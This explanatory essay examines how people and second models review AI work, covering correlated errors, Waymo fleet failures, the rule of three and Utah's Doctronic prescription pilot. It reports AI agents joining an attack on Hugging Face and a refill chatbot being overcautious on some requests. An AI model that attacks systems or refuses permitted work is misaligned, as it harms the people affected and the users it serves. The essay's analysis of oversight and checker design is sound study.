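A careful reviewer may also look for mistakes in the wrong places. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that institutions have spent centuries learning how people make mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because tired dealers make mistakes, and hospitals count surgical instruments so that none stays inside a patient. Such checks work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. People tend to make them at the edge of their knowledge, to make several together, and to show some uncertainty when they do.

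Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model's mistakes come at seemingly random times and with the same confidence as its correct answers. A senior lawyer checking a trainee's brief might concentrate on the difficult argument and skim the list of cases, because trainees don't invent cases. In a model's brief, the worst error may be in the list of cases.

Schneier and Sanders overstate how random models' errors are. GPT-5's failures on METR's tasks clustered heavily, and ChatGPT Health mainly missed the less obvious emergencies, as a person might. They also note that models share some human weaknesses, such as giving different answers when someone rewords a question. Still, a reviewer can't use experience of people to predict where a model's errors will cluster. Testing can reveal some of the pattern, but a new version of the model may change it.

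Some old checks still work well. Looking up every citation catches an invented court case whether a trainee or a model wrote it, because the supervisor doesn't have to guess which citations are wrong.

### Green's objection to required oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks requiring a human check can make matters worse. In a 2022 paper, he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can defend using one by promising that a person will correct it. It also lets the agency and the system's vendor shift the blame to that person when something goes wrong.

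The Tempe crash fits his argument well. Uber was testing software that it expected to fail, and the main protection for other people on the road was an employee who had to stay alert while almost nothing happened. She didn't, and the NTSB named her failure as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's safety failings as contributing factors.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before they adopt the system. He does not conclude that they should simply remove the human supervisor.

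There is good evidence that a check can help, and some of it comes from having a model check a human's work. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested a system that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician still examines the patient and makes the decisions. In a study of 39,849 visits, independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians who had the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI was testing its own model, and the study did not find a significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. But it took place in working clinics, whereas most of the other trials used written cases.

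This arrangement avoids much of what Bainbridge described. Clinicians stay in practice because they do the work themselves, and software can watch for errors without getting bored. Clinicians can still rely on the software too much. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested spoken suggestions during simulated consultations, also found a sign of overreliance.

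Green objects to people checking machines, so the Penda result, in which a machine checked people, doesn't refute him. It also offers little to a company that wants to save clinicians' time, since they still do all the original work. The evidence on people checking machines is mixed enough that Green's demand seems right. An organisation that relies on a reviewer should be able to say what share of errors that reviewer catches.

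### When review works

Reviewers do best when they know the task better than the model does, or can check its answer against something independent. The bird experts improved on the AI's results, while the people judging hotel reviews made them worse. A pharmacist can look up a drug's maximum dose even if the model that proposed the drug is better at diagnosis.

Supervisors also need few enough cases that they have time to review each one properly. This favours holding the few actions that nobody could undo for approval and letting harmless ones through, so that requests stay rare enough for someone to read them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, although the analysis can't show that the division was the cause.

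Directing a reviewer's attention can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, produced with three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group got both aids together, the trial can't show which one helped.

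A model's explanation is a less dependable aid. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the effect on radiologists depended on the explanation's format. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

The reviewer must also be able to reject the model's work. A doctor who has to review 200 refill requests before lunch, or a programmer whose manager counts completed changes, has a reason to approve whatever looks plausible.

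Finally, someone has to measure what the reviewers miss. The simplest way is to plant known errors among the real cases, as the trials did. Bainbridge warned that adding artificial failures can make operators distrust a system, so the planted errors should be few, and someone must remove any that the reviewers miss. Without such a test, a high rate of agreement between reviewer and model is ambiguous. The agreement rates in Utah's prescribing pilots have this weakness, because a doctor who had stopped reading would agree with every renewal.

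## Failures shared by every copy

A reviewer can deal with errors that arrive one at a time, but copies of the same system can all make the same error at once. A thousand human clerks make partly different mistakes, because they learned the job in different places and get tired at different hours. They also share some errors, such as when they all follow a manual with a wrong figure. A thousand copies of one language model have identical training and often identical instructions, so a request that misleads one copy will probably mislead most of the others. The copies still differ somewhat, because their output varies at random and each works on its own inputs. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, about 700 of some 1,200 joined in.

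Suppose each of 1,000 workers has a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day. Together they average ten errors a day, and if the errors are independent, fewer than two days in a thousand will have more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a system share a fault that some condition triggers on 1% of days, causing every copy to make a serious error, and that they make no other errors. The average is still ten errors a day, but 99 days in 100 have none and the other has 1,000.

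The total harm would be equal too if every error were equally harmful, but errors usually do more harm when they come together, because the people who correct them can handle only so many at a time. The shared fault is also easier to miss in testing, since a 100-day trial would have a 37% chance of finding no errors.

### Fleets that stopped

About 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's remote-operations centre and all stopped, trapping another driver. Cummings, who described the incident in IEEE Spectrum, warned that stopped cars can block emergency vehicles. She did not give a date or describe a repair.

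Many of Waymo's cars ran into the same problem at once on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes asks a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent requests faster than the helpers could answer, and some cars waited in the road.

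During San Francisco's December power outage, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area and stopped 1,593 times, The Voice of San Francisco reported. That count covers stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. A city employee who called Waymo's emergency line spent 53 minutes on hold.

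Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days. To fix the problem, it gave every car information about power cuts so that it crosses dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent another backlog, but it also means that a person confirms fewer crossings. Waymo's injury-crash rate reflects none of this, because it doesn't count delays to ambulances.

### Two recalls

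In the United States, drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator NHTSA, describes how a software release dated 20 August 2025 made this feature hazardous by changing how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

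All 3,067 driverless cars in the fleet had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October and had corrected every car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The formal recall came in December, but no car had to go back to a garage.

The correction may not have been enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the correction on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the whole fleet had the new software, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

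Waymo's recall of June 2026 covered 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the triggers as ramp-closure signs and rows of cones. The software either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, and the cars drove into the closed lanes at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving and then, by 29 June, installed new software on every car that recognises the zones better and slows the car when it may be in one.

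The filing gives dates for 13 of these events, all between 11 April and 18 May. Five happened in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. A company that planned for the average of one event every three days would have been unprepared for either day.

This fault also recurred. In November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, and California barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions, and it also temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

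### One correction for the whole fleet

Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, whereas what one human driver learns from a mistake does not pass to other drivers. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water and slowed down, but drove on. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted where and when its 3,791 driverless cars could operate if such roads might flood.

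The school-bus and construction cases suggest that a correction can reach every car and still be inadequate. The flood restrictions also had limits. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

An update can also spread a fault as quickly as a repair. Companies can reduce that risk by updating a few cars first and watching for problems. The August release was in limited use until mid-September, but those weeks apparently did not expose the fault, perhaps because too few of the updated cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The first known school-bus case came on 22 September.

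### When the model changes

Most companies that use a language model don't run it themselves. Their software sends each request to the developer's servers and specifies a model by name. If the name refers to whichever version is newest, thousands of workflows switch models on the day the developer releases an update. They keep using instructions that the companies wrote and tested with the old model.

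A new model can be better overall but worse at a particular job. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 invented legal citations about five times as often as the best version of the older GPT-4o. People who drafted court papers on ChatGPT's free service would have moved to a less reliable model for that task without choosing to.

An average error rate can hide a sharp rise in errors for some users. Suppose 5,000 companies each run one workflow of equal size, with a 2% error rate. An update halves the rate in 4,900 of the workflows but raises it to 40% in the other 100, perhaps because the new model responds differently to an instruction they share. The overall rate falls from 2% to about 1.8%, so the developer sees an improvement even though errors jumped at 100 companies at the same time.

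Waymo owns its cars, knows which software each one runs and can see how it behaves around a school bus. A language model's developer often doesn't know what a customer's workflow is supposed to produce, and the customer doesn't know exactly what the developer changed. The customer can protect itself by requesting a specific version and staying on it until it has tested the next one on its own past cases. This protection is temporary, because developers eventually retire old versions.

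### Do models from different companies fail together?

Buying models from several companies would protect against shared faults if those models failed on different questions. Kim and colleagues tested whether models fail in the same ways in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using 349 models from one public leaderboard, 71 from another and 20 in a test with résumés. For the leaderboards, they measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

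The researchers found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

This measure shows whether models fail in the same way, but for a company that wants one model to check another, it matters more whether they fail on the same questions. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated ρ on RewardBench, a test in which a model judges which of two answers is better. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini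 family. On that test, choosing a checker from another leading company would have done almost nothing to reduce shared errors.

Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong and seem to fail together, as would have happened with the provisions that the government's lawyers had missed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places. Its possible explanations include similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not distinguish between them.

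### A second model as the reviewer

If two models have the same error rate, e, the chance that both are wrong about a case is:

chance that both err = e² + ρe(1 − e)

If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates, or 0.25%. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises that to about 2.6%, roughly ten times as much.

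| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Cases in which both models err (e = 5%) | Share of the first model's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.07 | 0.58% | 88% |
| 0.42 | 2.2% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

Catching half of the errors is still far better than rejecting 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Human reviewers' errors are also correlated with the model's because of automation bias. A doctor who sees a wrong recommendation before deciding is more likely to make the same mistake.

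The formula treats every shared error as uncaught, but when two models give different wrong answers, their disagreement would reveal a problem. This may not help much in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Somebody also needs to settle disagreements between the models. If each model has a 5% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, exactly one is wrong in nearly 5% of cases. If a person decides those cases, the second model cuts the reviewer's reading to about one case in 21, but it doesn't replace the reviewer. The first model would be wrong in half of those cases, so the reviewer would find errors often enough to have a reason to keep looking. If nobody is available, the system can decline to act whenever the models disagree, but this is safe only if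 the decision can wait.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were worth about two independent votes. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives about the same answer for nine judges with a correlation of 0.42. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Correlation isn't the only possible reason, because weaker models can outvote a better one even when their errors are independent.

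Having several models vote doesn't help when they all get a question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 such questions among more than 12,000 in a test of 37 models. In *STRIVE* (2026), a small test of how well models judge plausibility, all 11 models missed the same five of the 30 items that were hardest to settle, though people and models may simply disagree on some of them.

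### Choosing a checker that fails differently

A less accurate checker can be more useful if its errors are different. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of a group of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose an open-weight model that is wrong 20% of the time checks a leading model that is wrong 5% of the time. Both would be wrong in about 1.6% of cases, compared with 2.2% for two such leading models whose errors have a correlation of 0.42. But the open-weight model and the leading model would disagree in about 22% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the two leading models, so the gain in safety would require settling four times as many cases.

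Tools other than language models can add more protection than a different model. A program that looks up a case number in a court database does not share a language model's tendency to invent cases, and a limit on what an access token can delete applies to every copy of every model. These safeguards have faults too, such as gaps in the database, but the faults have little to do with how the model works. The safeguards cover only what someone can write down as a rule, so they can more easily confirm that a case exists than that it supports the argument.

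The checker also needs its own evidence. If two models read the same out-of-date medication list, both may renew a drug that the patient's doctor has stopped, however differently their developers trained them. Asking the patient what they are taking now or checking a recent hospital letter could expose the mistake. A second model that sees only the first one's summary can't even detect what the summary left out.

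## How much evidence is needed before the human steps back

Companies that want to stop checking an AI system's work usually point to a run of cases without a serious error. Such a run is evidence, but it proves less than most people expect, especially about rare, severe errors.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance, p, of failing on every case, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set that chance to 5%:

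(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, dividing 3 by a target failure rate gives the number of cases a system must complete without a failure to support that rate at 95% confidence. After 300 cases without a failure, for example, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but a system that failed on more than 1% of cases would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once in those 300.

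| Target | Clean run needed |
|---|---|
| One error in 1,000 decisions | 3,000 decisions |
| One serious error in 100,000 decisions | 300,000 decisions |
| US drivers' death rate, about 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

The third row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, which would show only that the cars were no worse than people. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, the distance over which human drivers would have about 96 deaths. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes their conclusion that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety"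 and need other ways to demonstrate safety.

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost the distance in the table, but one had been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Counting that death as one failure raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7 and the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

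The rule also helps in judging smaller claims. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, because its cars have had none there in 8.6 million miles. By the rule, their rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. An average driver would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars have driven 67.1 million miles without one, which lowers the upper bound to 0.04, well below the human benchmark of 0.15.

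Testing an aircraft to the standard in the last row would take 1,000 aircraft more than 340 years of continuous flight, so designers rely on calculation instead. If two independent systems each fail once in about 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The method works only if the failures are independent, so it can't be applied to two language models that tend to make the same mistakes.

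For a language model, 300,000 decisions is a large but manageable number. A doctor who spent three minutes on each would need 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. A company with 50 doctors could do it in two months.

### What breaks the rule

The rule assumes that the system being released is the one that produced the clean run. If a developer changes the software, the old cases are evidence about the old version. Some of that evidence still applies when the change is small, but nobody has a formula for how much, and small changes can matter. The update that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses came after tens of millions of driverless miles. A company that uses a language model through a developer's servers may not know the model has changed.

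Evidence is also weaker when conditions change. Waymo's miles in Phoenix are poor evidence of how its cars would drive in snow. Similarly, people who volunteer to try a medical chatbot in its first months may be healthier or more organised than those who use it later, so its early results may not hold for later users.

Undetected errors are a more serious problem for language models than for cars, because a bad decision counts as a success unless somebody notices it. If reviewers catch only 60% of serious errors, 300,000 decisions with no error found support an upper bound on the serious error rate of one in 60,000, rather than the one in 100,000 they would support if reviewers caught every error. Supporting the lower bound would take 500,000 decisions with no error found. The adjustment is larger if the errors reviewers miss are the most dangerous ones.

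Finally, the cases have to be independent. Ten renewals for one patient, all based on the same incomplete medical history, are closer to one trial than to ten.

### How Waymo removed the driver

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and for years its cars had trained drivers who could take over. Waymo began testing with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in 2017, and opened its driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

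Waymo did not wait until it had enough driverless miles to prove the cars safe. A paper it published that month covered 6.1 million miles with trained drivers in the Phoenix area, but only 65,000 without them. Even if those 65,000 miles had passed without an injury crash, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the injury crash rate at 46 per million miles, about 12 times today's human benchmark.

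The supervised miles were more useful because, whenever a driver took over, Waymo's engineers simulated what the car would have done if left alone. The paper counted 47 collisions and other contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulation. A good supervisor prevents the failures that a supervised test is meant to count, and the simulations avoid this basic problem.

Waymo also ran its software through billions of simulated miles, limited the service to a mapped area of wide, dry suburban streets, and wrote the kind of safety case that Shladover wants from every developer. Once the service worked in Phoenix, the company expanded to harder cities one at a time, and it did not take paying passengers on freeways until late 2025. It still says that it judges readiness by the safety case, and describes its crash data as "retrospective validation". The statistical proof came later, from miles that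 the cars could cover only because they no longer had human drivers.

Each of these steps has some counterpart for a language model.

| Waymo's step | Counterpart for a language model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Running the model on past cases or simulated users | Real users say things that nobody put in the test |
| Supervised miles | A person approves each output, and the company records disagreements | Reviewers miss errors, and harm may appear weeks later |
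| A limited service area | A list of permitted tasks | Cases on the list can still differ widely |
| A safety case | A written argument to a regulator or customer | Much less experience of which arguments hold up |
| Staged expansion | Approval of each output, then audits, then samples | Checking falls as the number of cases grows |

Supervised testing is easier for language models than it was for cars. Waymo had to simulate what would have happened if its safety driver had not intervened, whereas a chatbot that handles prescription refills records its decision before the doctor sees it. Testing in simulation is harder, because a simulated car obeys known physics, but a simulated patient is scripted by a person or another model and may leave out the vague or contradictory answers that cause problems in practice.

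### Doctronic's pilot in Utah

Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals uses most of these steps. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025, and the service went live in January 2026.

A patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. It must refer a case to a physician if the information conflicts, for instance when the pharmacy database shows a newer dose than the bottle. Patients can also ask for a physician.

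The original list of 192 drugs ranges from vitamin E and melatonin to apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding if someone overlooks an interaction. The list excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that it also excludes drugs for pain management, but it includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib, so that exclusion must be narrower than reported.

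Under the agreement, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews all of them afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% each month. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of, and either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or be able to pay claims itself. Insurance compensates patients after an error, but it is little evidence of how often errors happen, because insurers have no long record of such claims to base prices on.

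Press reports in January described the first stage as 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the signed agreement set it at 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. Each advance still needs the office's approval.

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which went to a second physician. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate.

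The second figure is biased in the system's favor. A second physician reviewed only cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so this review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the first physician had wrongly approved a renewal, nobody checked it again. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent evaluation. Percentages are also hard to interpret without the number of cases. If there were 200 recommendations, for example, the 95% interval around 91% would run from about 86% to 94%.

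The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If that holds up, many of their disagreements with the AI reflect ordinary differences of opinion between doctors. The finding doesn't rule out rare errors that any doctor would recognise as dangerous.

The system passed the other 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those, or about 9% of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the AI would then be approving borderline cases, where the earlier reviews provide the least evidence of how well it will do.

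### What 250 clean renewals would show

If physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 renewals, the rule of three would bound the rate of serious errors at 3/250, or 1.2%. That rate would still allow 12 serious errors in the next 1,000 renewals. A system that makes one serious error in every 1,000 renewals would have about a 78% chance of making none in the first 250. If physicians found none in the next 1,000 either, the bound would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%.

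Few people would guess that the serious error rate is as high as 1.2%, since most renewals are routine and many of the drugs are mild. The bound is based only on this part of the trial, and other evidence can reasonably lower the estimate. Doctronic cites its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But two of the study's authors founded the company, urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and the 0.8% mismatch rate is about as large as the 1.2% bound.

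Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each group is clearly better than reviewing 250 patients overall, who might have included hardly any users of some types of drug. If the state's groups match the nine classes in the original list, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance. If they find no serious errors, the upper bound on the overall rate of such errors will be about 0.13%, but the bound within each group will still be 1.2%.

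The groups can also be too broad. On the original list, apixaban shares a class with aspirin and three other drugs, so the 250 reviews required for that class could include very few apixaban renewals. Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the evidence further. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, says many people renew a second or third prescription almost immediately, and those renewals rely on the same patient's answers.

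The agreement names the measures for moving to the next stage, including the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no passing score for any of them. Utah's newer pilots are stricter. In pilots where an AI recommends a new treatment, such as Nolla Health's acne service, the office requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no cases where the software misses a condition that should have stopped it. Doctronic's results would fail the 95% test on the first physician's opinion but pass on the combined figure. The requirement about missed conditions is more useful because it covers the errors most likely to hurt someone, but how much either result shows depends on the number of cases.

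The office says it asks for more evidence as the possible harm grows, but a fixed 250 for every group doesn't do that. It may be more than enough for vitamins but is very little for blood thinners.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, they said, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

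In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said that a patient who comes in for a prescription renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. The chatbot asks about new symptoms, but it can't notice a rash that the patient doesn't think is worth reporting.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. That was a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it didn't answer the board's concern about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing renewals in advance. The American College of Physicians (ACP) focused on that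 change, objecting to any plan for an AI to approve renewals without a physician's review at the time.

The objections also assume that doctors review refills carefully. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, likewise judged the chatbot's lack of access to full health records against the information prescribers normally have when they renew a drug. Ordinary practice is the right comparison, but the pilot has no group of patients whose renewals go through an ordinary clinic, so it can't show whether the chatbot makes more or fewer serious errors than busy doctors do. A randomised trial could show this, and the state's slides list clinical trials as one possible model for licensing medical AI, alongside a supervised "digital residency".

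Since the dispute, the medical board has gained a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, and the office has removed two drugs from the list. In July the Associated Press reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, but in October the pilot was still in its first stage. The agreement's 12-month term ended that month. Any extension required a new decision by the office, and it is unclear whether it has made one.

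### The cost of waiting

If a system would help people, every month of extra testing also delays the benefits. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of possible futures, earlier release nearly always saved more lives, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

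A simplified calculation shows why waiting for much safer driverless cars can lead to more deaths. About 39,000 Americans died on the roads in the year before a neurosurgeon's newspaper article that Schneier quotes. If driverless cars did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 390 deaths a year by being 10% safer than people, and about 3,510 by being 90% safer. Suppose they will become 90% safer in 15 years whether or not anyone releases them now. Releasing them now, when they are 10% safer, would save 5,850 more lives over those 15 years than waiting, and more if driving on real roads helps them improve faster.

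The result depends on early release not delaying the better cars. If an early series of deaths led to a ban that delayed the 90% safer car by two years, the delay would cause about 7,020 more deaths and more than cancel the gain. Such a reaction is plausible, since Cruise lost its California permit after one badly handled crash.

The two RAND studies are also hard to combine. Releasing a car that is 10% safer requires knowing that it is, and estimating a death rate to within 10% takes about 35 billion miles. In practice a regulator would have to rely on injury crashes, which are common enough to show a large difference much sooner, and on indirect evidence like Waymo's.

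The neurosurgeon compared the situation to a medical trial stopped early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. The comparison currently suits Waymo better than it suits most AI systems, because researchers stop a trial early based on results they already have.

Supporters of AI prescribing make a similar argument about patients who can't easily see a doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, 24 of Utah's 29 counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported that Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. Pavelle says that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the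 problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. Those figures would imply about 37,500 deaths a year, close to the number of road deaths. But Pavelle is selling a product meant to address this problem, and he includes people who can't afford the medicine, whom easier renewals wouldn't help.

Whether to release a chatbot that renews prescriptions without a doctor's review depends partly on how many patients would otherwise run out of pills. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 patients each renew one prescription through the chatbot. Without it, 1,000 of them would have run out for a while, and one in 200 of those would have come to serious harm, so the chatbot prevents five cases. If one renewal in 5,000 does serious harm that a reviewing doctor would have prevented, it causes two, and releasing it is better than withholding it. If only 200 of the patients would have run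 out, it prevents one case and still causes two, so withholding it is better.

Both numbers are unknown in Utah. Supporting an error rate of one in 5,000 would take 15,000 renewals without an error, 60 times the number in the first stage. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. That order protects patients, but it means nobody can yet say how much patients lose by waiting.

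### Is the alternative really no care?

According to Medical Economics (2026), patients the chatbot turns down can have a free video visit with a physician, and Doctronic's ordinary video visits cost $39. A renewal through the chatbot costs $4. The $39 fee could be an obstacle for someone with little money, but that is a different problem from having no doctor within reach.

More importantly, patients in the first stage already get the chatbot, and a physician only has to approve what it proposes. Keeping the physician takes a few minutes of a doctor's time and adds a delay of perhaps a few hours. At three minutes each, one doctor could approve about 20 renewals an hour. The argument for removing the physician is strongest if demand outgrows the supply of doctors, or if patients often need an answer at night. Waiting to remove the physician could do much more harm in a place with no doctors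 at all, but even there a doctor elsewhere in the state could approve renewals remotely.

Early release also changes who bears the consequences of errors. Schneier contrasts the neurosurgeon's article with the book *Driving Intelligence*, whose author objects that a drug company couldn't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people die of cancer anyway. A commenter on Schneier's post replied that researchers expect some deaths in a trial, and stop it when patients do worse on the treatment than without it. The commenter is right about the statistics, but unlike patients in a trial, pedestrians near driverless cars haven't agreed to take part. Doctronic's patients do consent, but they can't judge an error rate that even the state doesn't know. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it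 is uncertain how far the company would be responsible if a patient were harmed, because the courts have barely had to consider such claims.

RAND's case relies on the cars getting better after release, which is plausible because cars record their own crashes and near misses. Doctronic could learn less about its refill chatbot's errors after release than before. In the first stage, a physician gives an opinion on every renewal. By the third, at least 90% of renewals get no such opinion, and the company hears about harm from them only if a patient, pharmacist or doctor reports it. A patient who bleeds three weeks after a renewal may go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of Doctronic. To keep learning, the company or the state would have to follow up patients routinely, for example by matching renewals with later hospital admissions.

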